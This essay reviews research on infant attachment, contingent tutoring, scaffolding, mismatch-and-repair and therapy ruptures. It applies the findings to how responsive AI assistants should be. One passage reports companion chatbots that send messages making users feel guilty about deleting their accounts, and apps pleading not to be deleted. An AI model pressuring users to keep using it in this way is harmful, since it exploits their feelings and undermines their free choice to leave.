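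*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* gives the friction view's answer, predicting that people will stop seeking empathy from one another and stop giving it. Asking another person for sympathy is often an imposition and may bring unwelcome advice, while a chatbot offers compassion at any time without either drawback. The prediction about seeking looks too strong at present, because *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. The prediction about giving is harder to dismiss, at least for people who have a friend to ask, because when they talk to a chatbot about a bad day instead, the friend loses a chance to help without having a say in it.

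### How an adult with an assistant differs from an infant

Supporters of responsiveness can also challenge the friction view's original comparison with infancy. An adult already has a formed self, has other relationships and can leave, and an assistant has no hurt feelings to mend. These differences weaken Bowlby's argument as well as Winnicott's. If adults are too unlike babies for Winnicott's theory of gradual failure to apply, observations of babies can't show that prompt help makes adults independent either. Feeney's research is on adults, but it concerns their bonds with other people.

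It is doubtful that people form attachment bonds with chatbots. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025. Dolan (2026) explains their test for attachment in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. A person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploration, and suffers when separated from them. The researchers concluded that the bonds people reported, though meaningful to them, fell short of demonstrated attachment. The evidence for a distinct behavioural addiction was also insufficient.

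The review is small and not presented as exhaustive. The records of its original search had not survived, so the team had to check every source again. It also found that researchers use words such as "attachment" and "dependence" loosely, so attachment may exist where nobody has properly measured it. Even so, the result means that nobody can yet claim that a chatbot gives its users a secure base, and that critics can't take a user's fondness for a chatbot as a sign of addiction.

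Hartford and Stein answer the claim that adults already have a formed self by arguing that development continues after childhood, and that adults still have much of the hardest work ahead in learning to understand themselves and relate to others. They borrow a saying from child psychology that the best toys are 90% child and 10% toy. Their answer rebuts the view that adults have finished growing, but the comparison with toys is less convincing. A child whose toy does everything is left pressing a button, while an adult whose assistant does the accounts may do something more demanding instead.

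Other relationships protect most adults from depending on one source of care. *Attachment Networks in Committed Couples* found that people in couples relied mainly on their partners but also on their mothers, and on their fathers as a secure base. Proponents of the friction view reply that an assistant can displace these people. A summary by Harvard's D3 research institute describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. On this evidence, the objection holds for some companion apps but not for ordinary assistants.

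In principle, a user can easily leave an AI assistant by deleting an account, whereas a baby can't change its mother. In practice, some users struggle to leave. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes users caught up in roleplay, companionship or endless rounds of questions. According to Neuroscience News, the study drew on hundreds of user experiences, including failed attempts to quit, and criticised companies for messages that make people feel guilty about deleting their accounts. Some users also grieve when a companion changes. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes an interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches destroyed trust and led people to abandon the relationship. Leaving can therefore be difficult or painful for some users, but a study of troubled users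 can't show how common this is.

The remaining difference is in repair, the return from a mismatch to an exchange that fits. When the man snaps at his friend, both of them have something to put right, but when he snaps at an assistant, he can close the window, and as far as anyone can tell nothing on the other side needs an apology. A supporter of responsiveness may conclude that he has no reason to want friction from it. Those who favor friction object that someone who talks mostly to a partner without needs gets no practice at accommodating one who has them. They have a point, but the man needs that practice with his friend, and an assistant that pretended to be hurt wouldn't provide it. A companion app that pleads with him not to delete it is closer to the pattern Bowlby saw behind clinging children, in which the one who should be giving care asks for it instead.

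## The case that the kind of help matters more than the amount

When a child starts struggling with a shoelace, one parent may respond at once but let the child do the tying, while another, just as quick and kind, ties the shoe. Supporters of the scaffolding view think differences like this decide whether help builds agency.

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) described this kind of help and called it scaffolding. A tutor worked with 30 children aged three to five who had to fit 21 wooden blocks into a pyramid. She let them do as much as they could and handled the blocks only when verbal help failed. Her job included winning a child's interest, narrowing down the possible moves, keeping the child on the task, pointing out what mattered, demonstrating, and keeping frustration bearable. The education writer Carl Hendrick observes in *We Need to Talk About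 Scaffolding* that half of these functions concern motivation, and that teachers who borrow the idea often forget that half. The study didn't compare this way of tutoring with others, so it couldn't show that children learn more from it.

Helpers can find it hard to step back. In *The Why?*, a 2002 keynote address, Wood described two six-year-olds working out whether they had 18 pence. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one, got to 14 and said no. The girl picked up the coin, called it ten, and counted on slowly through the pennies. Then the boy counted from 10 to 18 himself, and the next day he could do such tasks alone. Wood had chosen children on the verge of grasping the idea, and most of the other young helpers were less skilled than the girl.

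Wood thought that seeing someone fail at a task one can do creates an urge to step in, and that resisting this urge all day is one reason teachers of young children get so tired. Nobody has shown that AI assistants feel this urge, but training on ratings may have a similar effect if raters prefer a finished answer to a hint.

### The contingent tutoring rule

Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, sorted a tutor's help into five levels, each of which leaves the learner less to do than the one before. The tutor gives more specific help immediately after the learner fails, and makes the next help less specific after the learner succeeds. Wood called this contingent teaching, because the help depends on what the learner has just done. The table shows Wood's examples of each level with the blocks, beside examples for a pupil who has to multiply out (x + 3)².

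| Level | Kind of help | With the blocks | With (x + 3)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General prompt | Tells the child to make something | Says the answer isn't right yet and suggests another look |
| 2 | Specific instruction | Asks for four big blocks | Asks for the area of every part of a square with sides x + 3 |
| 3 | Pointing things out | Points to the blocks needed | Draws the square in four parts and points to the two missing ones |
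| 4 | Preparing the step | Turns the blocks so that peg faces hole | Labels the sides of each part, leaving only the multiplying and adding |
| 5 | Demonstration | Puts the blocks together | Writes x² + 3x + 3x + 9 = x² + 6x + 9 |

Suppose the pupil writes x² + 9. The tutor starts at level 1 and says that something is missing. The pupil checks and gets x² + 9 again, so the tutor moves to level 2 and asks for the area of every part of the square. The pupil draws a square but finds only the two corner areas, x² and 9. At level 3, the tutor points to the two strips between them. The pupil sees that each strip measures 3 by x, adds 3x twice, and reaches x² + 6x + 9. For the next problem, (x + 5)², the tutor offers no more than a level 2 instruction, and a pupil who manages with that gets only a general prompt the time after. If L is the level of the last help, and the tutor moves one level at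 a time, the rule is:

next level = L + 1 after a failure, up to 5

next level = L − 1 after a success, down to 1

Once the pupil succeeds with only a general prompt, the tutor can stop helping. A chatbot that answers the original problem with a full solution starts at level 5.

### Testing the rule

Wood reported that the more often mothers taught contingently, the more of the pyramid their four-year-olds could build alone afterwards. But quick learners may also be easier to teach contingently, so in 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton ran an experiment with 32 children, eight for each of four teaching methods. The children taught contingently did far better, with effects ranging from d = 3.25 to d = 5.69, according to Hendrick (0.8 already counts as large). Effects that size from groups of eight should have raised doubts, but teacher-training courses taught the rule, and nobody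 published a direct replication for more than forty years.

*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Tutors demonstrated, gave only verbal instructions, alternated between the two, or taught contingently. The contingent group did no better than the others when the children worked alone afterwards. Hendrick points out that the other three methods produced much the same results as in 1978. Only the original contingent group stood out, and its eight children had made far more attempts at the task, so they may have been unusually keen.

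Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* quotes Nienke Smit, who led the replication, as saying that scaffolding is more complex than a step-by-step plan. Smit doesn't conclude that it never works. Many of the children lost focus, and older learners might respond differently. Still, the best-known experiment in favour of the rule no longer supports it.

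A classroom experiment with older students gave a mixed result. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues studied 30 teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15, who worked in small groups on a project about the European Union. When groups worked on their own for longer, highly contingent support led to higher achievement than less contingent support, after controlling for effort. Less contingent support was more effective when teachers helped often. This complicates the scaffolding view, because the kind of help it favors worked better only when teachers helped less often. It also gives some reason to worry about a tutor that is always available.

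Computer support seems to help people learn. *Synthesizing results from empirical research on computer-based scaffolding*, a meta-analysis of 144 experimental studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, found an average effect of 0.46 on cognitive outcomes, on a scale much like Cohen's d. A member of the project, commenting on Multiplex, a website for videos about education research, reported that in its interim results it made no difference whether the software added or withdrew help as students went along. So the evidence for giving learners prompts and guidance is good, but the evidence that a tutor has to adjust them step by step is much weaker.

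### Too much help and too little

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who design tutoring software, called the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma." LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* explains that students who get little help have to work things out, but they may flounder and waste time. Students who get a lot of help receive information they would never have found, but they may pay less attention or fail to form lasting memories. The dilemma is hard to turn into advice, because someone who recommends neither too much help nor too little can explain any result afterwards, unless they say beforehand which learners need which help.

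Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, studied 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who learned algebra from a computer program with five levels of hint. The pupils decided when to ask for a hint, because the program couldn't distinguish an inactive pupil who was thinking from one who was stuck. Among those who began with little knowledge, pupils who tended to ask for help before risking an error learned more (r = 0.52, after adjusting for what they knew at the start). Among the more knowledgeable pupils, this tendency had no clear link with learning, but those who waited longer before asking did better (r = 0.59). Each group had only about 20 pupils and there was no random assignment, so these correlations are only tentative evidence that the timing of help affected learning.

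Weaker pupils asked for help after 11% of their errors, compared with 27% for stronger pupils. This is a problem for Winnicott's advice to wait for a signal, since beginners may not realise they are lost. One pupil, Max, made 13 errors in a row. Another, Hazel, asked for help continually, even on the simplest steps, and made only one error. A tutor worried about dependence might have cut her off, but she eventually asked less and made one of the largest gains in the study.

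### Which difficulties are worth keeping

The memory researcher Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994, long before *Against Frictionless AI* applied it to AI. Examples are spacing practice out, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling material instead of rereading it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (81% versus 75%) but less after a week (42% versus 56%). A student who judged the two methods by the five-minute results would have chosen rereading, the worse method for remembering the passage a week later. Bjork's term covers only difficulties that learners can overcome, which excludes problems they have no idea how to begin.

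Manu Kapur's work on productive failure goes further, because his students usually do fail at first. In one exercise, they have to work out which of several footballers scores most consistently before learning about standard deviation. Their methods mostly fall short, and the teacher then compares them with the correct one. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur found that students who tried problems before instruction outperformed those taught first by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of those taught first. Students learn from the failure because someone then explains the answer, so these studies don't support leaving people to struggle indefinitely.

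Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006 that beginners learn more from full guidance. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and a beginner searching for a solution has little attention left for learning how it works. A worked example shows every step, so the beginner doesn't have to search. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma* (2014), McLaren, van Gog and colleagues compared four kinds of teaching material and found that worked examples made the most efficient use of students' time and mental effort.

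As learners improve, the advantage of worked examples can shrink or reverse, because people who already know the steps gain more from solving problems themselves. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. It is a reason to reduce help over time even without Wood's rule. But McLaren and colleagues didn't find the effect. Their materials worked much the same for students with more and less prior knowledge.

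Kapur disagrees with Kirschner's group partly about what students should learn. A worked example quickly teaches a procedure, while an early failed attempt may show students why the procedure has to take the form it does. On either account, a complete answer from an assistant can teach a great deal if the user studies it and then tries the next problem alone. Both sides consider that work necessary, and a user who copies the answer and moves on skips it.

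### Supporting someone's autonomy

In self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, autonomy means acting willingly and for reasons one endorses, so a person can receive help and still act autonomously. A helper supports autonomy by taking the other person's point of view, offering real choices, explaining the reasons for any request, and avoiding pressure.

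Leaving someone alone does none of this. If the man with the insistent friend asks for advice, a controlling helper tells him to refuse and writes the message for him. A helper who leaves him alone says it's his decision and ends the conversation. A helper who supports his autonomy asks whether he cares more about the money or the friendship, takes his guilt seriously, and offers to read what he writes. This may well take the helper longer than writing the message.

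In 2010, Hyungshim Jang, Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci tested whether teachers have to choose between supporting autonomy and giving clear guidance. Observers rated 133 American high-school classrooms. Teachers who did more of one tended to do more of the other, and students were more engaged in classrooms with more of either. The study can't show that the teaching caused the engagement, since keen students also make it easier to teach this way, but it shows that a teacher can do both.

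Autonomy support and scaffolding can still conflict. If the man has thought about it and would rather have the message written for him, a helper who writes it respects his autonomy but teaches him nothing, while a tutor who insists on giving hints may teach him something against his will.

### What the other two views get right

On the scaffolding account, supporters of friction are right that learners must do some of the hard part themselves, but the difficulty should come from the task, not from a slow, cold or unreliable helper. Supporters of responsiveness are also right that help should come promptly once a struggle has stopped teaching anything, as Max's probably had by the tenth error. Ainsworth's cooperative mother, who builds on something the baby has started, helps in much the same way as Wood's tutor.

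An assistant that scaffolds would mainly have to give up one of the five parts of responsiveness, completeness. It could still reply kindly, quickly and at any hour. But fast replies may also hinder learning, since Wood and Wood's stronger pupils learned more when they waited before asking. Those pupils chose to wait, so a pause that an interface imposes on everyone may not have the same effect.

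Most of this evidence concerns skill. Less of it concerns persistence, which Julia Leonard and colleagues studied by having adults take over children's puzzles, or what people can do alone after using an AI tutor, and even less concerns judgement and feeling. Wood's pyramid has one correct solution, so a tutor can see at once whether a step has failed. Whether to lend money to a friend has no known correct answer, and an assistant that treated one choice as success and the other as failure would be steering the user.

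### Whether the person wants to learn

Wood's rules also depend on the learner trying to learn. Wood wrote that a helper can assist a child who is pursuing a goal, provided the helper can discover or infer that goal. Parents are well placed to do this. In recordings by Gordon Wells, three-year-olds began 70% of their exchanges with their parents, who knew enough about their lives to guess what the children wanted. Schools mostly avoid having to infer the goal by choosing it for the child.

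An assistant's users also begin most exchanges, but their requests often don't reveal what kind of help they want. A trainee accountant may ask for a spreadsheet formula in the same words as a caterer who will never need it again. Hints waste the caterer's time, while a finished formula deprives the trainee of some practice.

Hendrick reports that even some of the three-year-olds in the replication asked for more help immediately after receiving some, because they wanted the pyramid finished, while the tutor was trying to make them independent. He asks whose goal should prevail. Wood's rules can't settle this, since they cover how a tutor should pursue independence once somebody has chosen it as the goal.

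An assistant could ask people what they want, and often that would be enough, but the answer depends on when it asks. The trainee may want only the formula at ten at night with a report due, and a month later wish they had learned to write it. Inferring what people want from their behaviour is no easier, because someone who makes the same request every week may be failing to learn or may have sensibly decided not to bother. Wood and Wood suggested that a tutor could test a pupil like Hazel by withholding help and watching how she got on. That is reasonable in a lesson, where the purpose is learning, but the caterer didn't ask for a lesson. The man with the insistent friend may want both a message he can send tonight and the ability to refuse the next request without help.

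## What studies of infants and of therapy show about mismatch and repair

Tutoring experiments mostly test whether someone can do a task alone and don't test how people learn to bear frustration. Winnicott thought babies learn this from their mothers' small failures. To study it, psychologists have filmed mothers and babies face to face and coded the films second by second. They call it a mismatch when one partner's response doesn't fit the other's state or need, and either partner can repair it.

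Defenders of friction can draw on this research, but it bears on three different claims: that mismatches are normal, that babies do well when mismatches end quickly, and that extra mismatches would be good for babies. Only the third is a reason to make a helper less responsive, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Similarly, healthy children often catch colds, and a quick recovery is a good sign, but it doesn't follow that more colds would be good for them.

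### The mutual regulation model

Edward Tronick and Andrew Gianino proposed the mutual regulation model in the 1980s. According to the model, a young baby can calm itself a little, for example by looking away or sucking its fingers, but it relies on its caregiver for the rest. It signals its state through gaze, expression, posture and sounds. The caregiver responds, which changes the baby's state, and the baby's reaction affects what the caregiver does next.

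Suppose a mother tickles her four-month-old, who laughs and then looks away because it has had enough. She takes this for boredom and tickles harder. The baby frowns and arches its back, so she stops and waits. After a few seconds it looks back at her and they both smile. Here the mother repaired the mismatch, but the baby could have done so instead by getting used to the tickling.

In the model, a mismatch like this is a small stress that the baby has to cope with on its own for a few seconds, with help close by. Müller, Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, argue that repeated repairs give babies a sense that they are effective and can get over failures together with a partner. When repairs keep failing, babies come to distrust the partner.

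Winnicott expected babies to grow through frustration, whereas Tronick puts more weight on recovering from it. A baby can't recover from a mismatch that never happens, so Tronick's model also counts against perfect care. Müller and colleagues describe a perfectly matched pattern as neither possible nor desirable, because the baby would get no practice at turning stress into calm. That conclusion comes from the theory, and Procissi, Capelli and colleagues (2026) concede in *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness*, which Tronick co-wrote, that researchers have done little to test the model, largely because it is hard to capture how two people affect each other in real time.

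### The still-face procedure

In 1978 Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face procedure, which creates a mismatch in the laboratory. The baby is secured in a seat facing its mother for three episodes of two minutes each. In the first, she plays with the baby as she would at home. In the second, she faces the baby with a blank expression and doesn't speak to it or touch it. In the third, which researchers call the reunion, she starts playing again.

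According to *A break in parental interaction does not affect the temporal dependency*, babies look at the parent less, smile less and become more upset while the parent keeps a blank face, and they recover only partly when the parent starts interacting with them again. The effect appears from one month of age and is fully developed by six months.

The still face is the clearest case in this research of someone adding a mismatch on purpose, and its immediate effect is distress. Researchers use the procedure to see how babies cope, not to train them. Every baby normally goes through it, so there is no comparison group for judging whether the distress does any good later. The procedure also lasts two minutes, while ordinary mismatches tend to last seconds.

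### Where the 30% figure comes from

Popular accounts of Tronick's work often report that even healthy mother-baby pairs are in tune only about 30% of the time. Writers usually credit the figure to a 1989 study by Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn of 54 healthy pairs, with babies aged three to nine months. Researchers count a match when mother and baby show the same emotional or behavioural state at the same time. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* (Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues, 2018), a review of 82 studies, reports that matches in the 1989 study became more common as babies got older.

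A count of mismatches can include a good deal of ordinary and even excellent care, because a baby can be well cared for while its state differs from its mother's. A mother soothing a crying baby, for example, needs to stay calm. A baby that studies the strap of its seat while its mother smiles at it is also in a different state from her, but neither of them has anything to put right.

The percentage also depends on how many states the coders distinguish. If a mother and baby paid no attention to each other at all, they would still match some of the time by chance:

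P(match by chance) = m₁b₁ + m₂b₂ + m₃b₃ + …

Here m₁ is the share of time the mother spends in state 1, b₁ is the share the baby spends in it, and so on. If each divides the time equally among three states, they match by chance a third of the time, and with six states, a sixth of the time. A match rate of 30% could therefore mean close coordination or none, depending on how many states the researchers coded.

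Films of healthy pairs show that mismatch is normal, but they don't show that 30% is the best level, because it is only an average of what pairs do. Some studies in Provenzi and colleagues' review suggest that more matching is better. In one, babies whose pairs matched often in play spent about twice as much time in a positive mood during the rest of the still-face procedure as those whose pairs matched little. Pairs in which the mother was depressed matched less than others. But one study found that earlier mismatch didn't predict how much negative emotion babies showed at 13 months, which suggests that ordinary mismatches do little harm.

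### How quickly pairs repair a mismatch

Only four of the 82 studies in the review measured repair. One of them, of 65 mothers and their four-month-old babies, compared repair with a bodily sign of coping. The vagus nerve slows the heart, and under stress this slowing normally weakens so that the baby's body can respond. In pairs whose babies showed this change during the still face, mother and baby had repaired mismatches about once every six seconds while playing, compared with about once every ten seconds in the other pairs. Frequent repair may have taught the babies to cope, or babies who cope well may simply be easier to play with.

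Müller and colleagues followed pairs for longer. They filmed 58 German mothers and their babies, aged three to eight months, going through the still-face procedure. Twenty-two of the mothers had an anxiety disorder. The researchers timed how long each pair took in the reunion to reach a positive match, in which the mother smiled or spoke warmly while the baby smiled or at least looked at her. Nine pairs never reached one. The others took 8.9 seconds on average, and the slowest took 109.

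When the children were one to two years old, they went through the strange situation, a laboratory procedure in which a parent twice leaves the child and returns. Observers classify attachment mainly from how the child responds when the parent returns. Secure children take comfort and go back to playing. Avoidant children turn away, resistant children seek contact but struggle against it, and disorganised children behave in contradictory or fearful ways. Of the 58 children, 37 were classified as secure.

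Each extra second before the first match multiplied the odds of insecure attachment by 1.042, so a pair that took ten seconds longer had odds about 50% higher (1.042¹⁰ ≈ 1.5). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.005 to 1.110 per second, and it leaves out the nine pairs that never matched. A mother's anxiety disorder multiplied the odds by about 5.4.

Müller and colleagues also report that pairs with later-insecure babies were 48% less likely to achieve a repair. This comes from a separate calculation that includes the nine pairs, and it is easy to misread. It means that at any moment in the reunion, among pairs that had not yet matched, those with later-insecure babies were matching at 52% of the rate of the others. The gap in how many pairs eventually match is smaller. If 80% of pairs with secure babies had matched by a certain time, the expected share among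 the rest would be:

1 − (1 − 0.80)^0.52 ≈ 0.57

So 57% of pairs with later-insecure babies would have matched by then, compared with 80%.

The researchers say they cannot draw causal conclusions because they only observed these families. An easily upset baby might be slow to rejoin a game and also more likely to become insecurely attached, whatever its mother did. The study supports the claim that quick repair predicts secure attachment, though it included few pairs.

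This finding supports the friction view less than it seems to. The study measured how long the mismatch at the start of the reunion lasted, so a pair that matched immediately, with nothing to repair, counted as the fastest to repair. By this measure, pairs with less mismatch at the start had better prospects, which is also what someone who thinks babies simply need responsive mothers would have predicted. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare pairs that often mismatch and quickly recover with pairs that rarely mismatch.

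### The midrange model

The midrange model comes closer to that comparison. It is the hypothesis that moderate contingency predicts better development than very low or very high contingency. Contingency is how far one partner's behaviour can be predicted from what the other has just done, so a highly contingent pair isn't necessarily well matched. A mother who shakes a rattle every time her baby looks away is highly contingent, but she and the baby are mismatched each time. Supporters of the model suggest that a mother with very low contingency is disengaged and one with very high contingency is over-reactive, and that both leave a baby fewer chances to regulate itself.

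Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues proposed the mid-range model in 2001 after timing the sounds and pauses of mothers and babies. *Testing the mid-range model* (Mitsven, Prince and colleagues, 2021) summarises the 2001 results: babies were more likely to show disorganised attachment later if their mothers responded to their sounds at very high rates, or if the babies responded very closely to their mothers' pauses.

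In 2010 Beebe and colleagues published a more detailed study of 84 mother-infant pairs. They coded the pairs' gaze, expressions, touch and positioning when the babies were four months old, and compared these with attachment at twelve months. Müller and colleagues and Provenzi and colleagues both describe the results as clearly supporting the midrange model, with moderate contingency predicting secure attachment and both extremes predicting insecure attachment.

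The results were more mixed. How closely a mother's behaviour followed her baby's had fewer links with attachment than how closely the baby's followed hers, or how steady each partner's own behaviour was. Whether high or low contingency went with insecurity depended on who was responding and with what kind of behaviour. Mitsven and colleagues add that nobody had yet directly tested whether the relation between contingency and attachment was curved. The argument about assistants is about how the helper responds, but in this study the mother's responses predicted attachment least.

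In *Maternal responsiveness and sensitivity reconsidered*, Bornstein and Manian (2013) found that mothers who responded more contingently to their babies were rated more sensitive, but only up to a point. They filmed 335 mothers at home with babies of about five months and measured how contingently each mother responded, while observers separately rated her overall sensitivity. The ratings peaked when a mother's responses were just predictable enough to rule out chance, and fell as contingency increased further.

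The outcome in this study is an observer's opinion of the mother, so the study doesn't show that babies of highly contingent mothers fared worse. It does help explain how research on contingency can find a moderate level best while research on sensitivity finds that more is better. Observers apparently thought that a sensitive mother leaves some of her baby's signals unanswered.

### The largest test

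Mitsven and colleagues tested the model on 625 mother-infant pairs from an American study of children with and without exposure to drugs before birth. Most of the mothers were single, and 63% lived below the poverty line. Coders rated how positively engaged mother and baby each were, on a four-point scale, for each second of the still-face procedure at four months. A mother's responsivity, R, was how much higher her score tended to be when the baby's had been one point higher a second earlier, after adjusting for her own previous score. R averaged 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

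At 18 months, 57 of the children showed disorganised attachment. The analysis included both R and its square, which allows the risk to fall and then rise:

log-odds of disorganised attachment = c − 39.28R + 283.50R²

The term c stands for the constant and the effects of the other measures. The curve is lowest at R = 39.28 / (2 × 283.50) ≈ 0.07, very close to the average mother's value. With the other measures at their averages, the formula gives a risk of about 7% there. The risk rises to about 22% for a mother two standard deviations below average and to about 13% for a mother two above.

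This is the best evidence for the midrange model, but it supports only part of the model. The researchers had also expected mothers at both extremes to have more insecure children, but found no link between a mother's responsivity and whether her child was secure. The scores also cover the two minutes in which mothers were supposed not to respond. A mother who couldn't keep a blank face when her baby grew upset may therefore have scored as more responsive, and that difficulty might reflect something else about her, such as anxiety.

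No one in the study came near perfect responsiveness. A mother two standard deviations above the average moved by about an eighth of a point for each point her baby had moved. An assistant that answers every message is far outside this range, and it isn't doing quite the same thing. The nearest equivalent might be a chatbot whose tone follows every shift in the user's mood, sounding indignant or anxious whenever he is. If the finding applies to adults at all, it is more a reason to avoid that kind of mirroring than to avoid quick answers.

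### Sensitivity and security

Far more studies have examined sensitivity in Ainsworth's sense. In 1997, Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn combined 21 of these studies, covering 1,099 mother-infant pairs, and found a correlation of 0.24 between sensitivity and secure attachment. If half of mothers counted as sensitive and half of babies were secure, this would mean about 62% of sensitive mothers had secure babies, compared with 38% of other mothers. In 2024, Sheri Madigan and colleagues found a link of similar size in a much larger set of studies, and a slightly weaker one for fathers.

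Individual studies still differ in their results. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions*, a recent review, describes one research group that found less sensitive mothers were more likely to have disorganised children, and another that found no significant link between sensitivity and security. When the true correlation is about 0.25, small studies will often fail to detect it.

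These meta-analyses are evidence against the idea that ordinary parents should respond less well than they do. They can't entirely exclude harm at the top of the scale, because a correlation measures a linear trend, which can be positive even if the benefit levels off or reverses for a few very sensitive mothers. But excessive sensitivity would be odd, since a mother who crowds her baby isn't reading its signals well and should get a lower sensitivity score.

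People often quote a 50% figure in favour of imperfect care. It comes from *Secure Base Provision*, a 2020 study by Susan Woodhouse and colleagues of 83 low-income mothers and their babies. The researchers focused less on how promptly or gracefully a mother responded than on whether she eventually met the baby's need, for example by holding a crying baby against her chest until it was calm. Babies whose mothers did this about half the time tended to become securely attached. News reports turned this into the claim that parents need to get it right only half the time.

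The finding is reassuring for tired parents because it shows how much care was enough. It doesn't show that babies did worse when their mothers got it right 80% of the time, or that those mothers should aim lower. The study also observed families without changing how any of them behaved.

### A trial that taught mothers to respond more

Dymphna van den Boom (1994), in *The Influence of Temperament and Mothering on Attachment and Exploration*, did change it. She examined 588 newborns from low-income Dutch families to find 100 who were unusually irritable. Mothers of such babies often become passive. Once the baby stops crying, they leave it alone for fear of setting it off again, so it gets attention mainly when upset.

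When the babies were six months old, van den Boom randomly assigned half of the mothers to a training programme of three home visits, each about two hours long. She coached them during ordinary care to notice a signal from the baby, interpret it, choose a response and carry it out well. The mothers learned to copy what the baby did, try different ways of soothing it, play with it when it was content, and stay silent while it looked away. Observers visited some of the untrained mothers just as often, so that attention alone couldn't explain the results.

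By nine months, the trained mothers were much more responsive. Their babies cried less, were more sociable and explored toys in more sophisticated ways. They also scored higher on self-soothing, but this was a narrow measure that depended on sucking more and looking around less. At twelve months, 62% of babies in the trained group were securely attached, compared with 22% in the other group.

Because the training was assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause than any of the studies of repair or contingency. It also contradicts a simple version of the friction view, which implies that babies who get more help will do less for themselves. The babies who got more help later explored and soothed themselves more, as Bowlby's theory predicts.

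It is less clear which part of the training worked, because the trained mothers also talked to their babies more, offered them more toys and restrained them more often. Van den Boom delivered all the training herself, so the study doesn't show whether other trainers would do as well. She also cites two other programmes that had no significant effect on attachment, though neither was designed specifically to increase sensitivity.

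The trial also started with mothers who were responding too little. If the midrange model is right, raising their responsiveness would have moved them towards the middle, so the result fits both that model and the view that more is always better. Van den Boom warned against adopting "the more the better" as a guideline, and wondered whether ignoring some signals might teach a baby self-reliance. The trial didn't test this, because it didn't ask mothers who already responded well to change how much they responded.

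### Ruptures in psychotherapy

Evidence about adults comes from psychotherapy. Therapists speak of a rupture when their working relationship with a patient deteriorates, perhaps because the two disagree about the goals of treatment or the patient feels criticised. Some patients complain, while others go quiet or agree with everything. To repair the rupture, a therapist might ask about a patient's silence, admit to having misunderstood, and change approach.

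In 2018 Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found that repairing ruptures correlated at 0.29 with better results from therapy. As with mothers and babies, the cause is uncertain, because patients who are getting better anyway may find it easier to make up with their therapist. Eubanks and colleagues also combined six studies of programmes that trained therapists to repair ruptures. The average benefit for patients was smaller, at 0.11, and could easily have been due to chance.

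So repair predicts good outcomes in adults too, but the evidence that teaching repair produces them is weak. None of this research gives therapists a reason to cause ruptures. The misunderstandings arose during treatment, and the therapist's skill lay in noticing them, including those the patient was hiding.

This may be the most useful finding for the design of assistants. Suppose the man with the insistent friend dislikes the refusal the assistant drafted, but accepts it because it sounds sensible. If the assistant takes his acceptance as success, the mismatch goes unrepaired. It could instead ask whether the message sounds like him, which would make it easier for him to voice the disagreement he already has without creating a new one.

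### Whether extra mismatch would help

To test whether extra mismatch does any good, researchers would have to randomly assign some helpers who already respond well to respond less well, then compare the people each group helped months later. None of the studies of babies or patients did this. Few parents would agree to such a test on their babies, and few ethics committees would allow it. The test would be much easier with AI assistants, because a developer can change how a program responds to some users and not others.

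Even then, the kind of mismatch would matter. In Tronick's model, mismatches arise while two partners are trying to coordinate, and both learn from repairing them. An assistant that understands a request but withholds the answer by design isn't trying to coordinate, and in this respect it resembles the mother in the still-face procedure, who could respond but has instructions not to. If the assistant then answers as soon as the user complains, the user may learn only to complain sooner.

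Mothers in van den Boom's training also held back by staying silent when their babies looked away, so each pause was a response to something the baby had done. Similarly, if the man reads the assistant's draft and stops typing, the assistant could leave him to think instead of immediately offering three more versions.

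## Whether taking over a task weakens persistence and skill

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), the psychologist Julia Leonard and colleagues directly tested the effect of taking over, which they could do because finishing a puzzle for a child probably does no lasting harm. Four- and five-year-olds worked on two puzzles with an adult, who took over and solved both for some children and taught others how to solve them. Each child then received a box that was impossible to open, and the researchers measured how long the child kept trying.

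Children gave up on the box sooner if the adult had taken over, even in the third study, where the adult presented the takeover differently. Children who had been taught tried for about as long as a baseline group, so the difference seems to come from a drop in persistence after the adult took over.

Opening a box takes few of the skills that a puzzle teaches, so lack of practice can't easily explain the result. The children may have learned that adults finish whatever is hard, or that this adult thought them incapable. But the adult stepped in unasked and the test followed soon after, so the experiment can't show what happens when a child asks for help, or how long the effect lasts.

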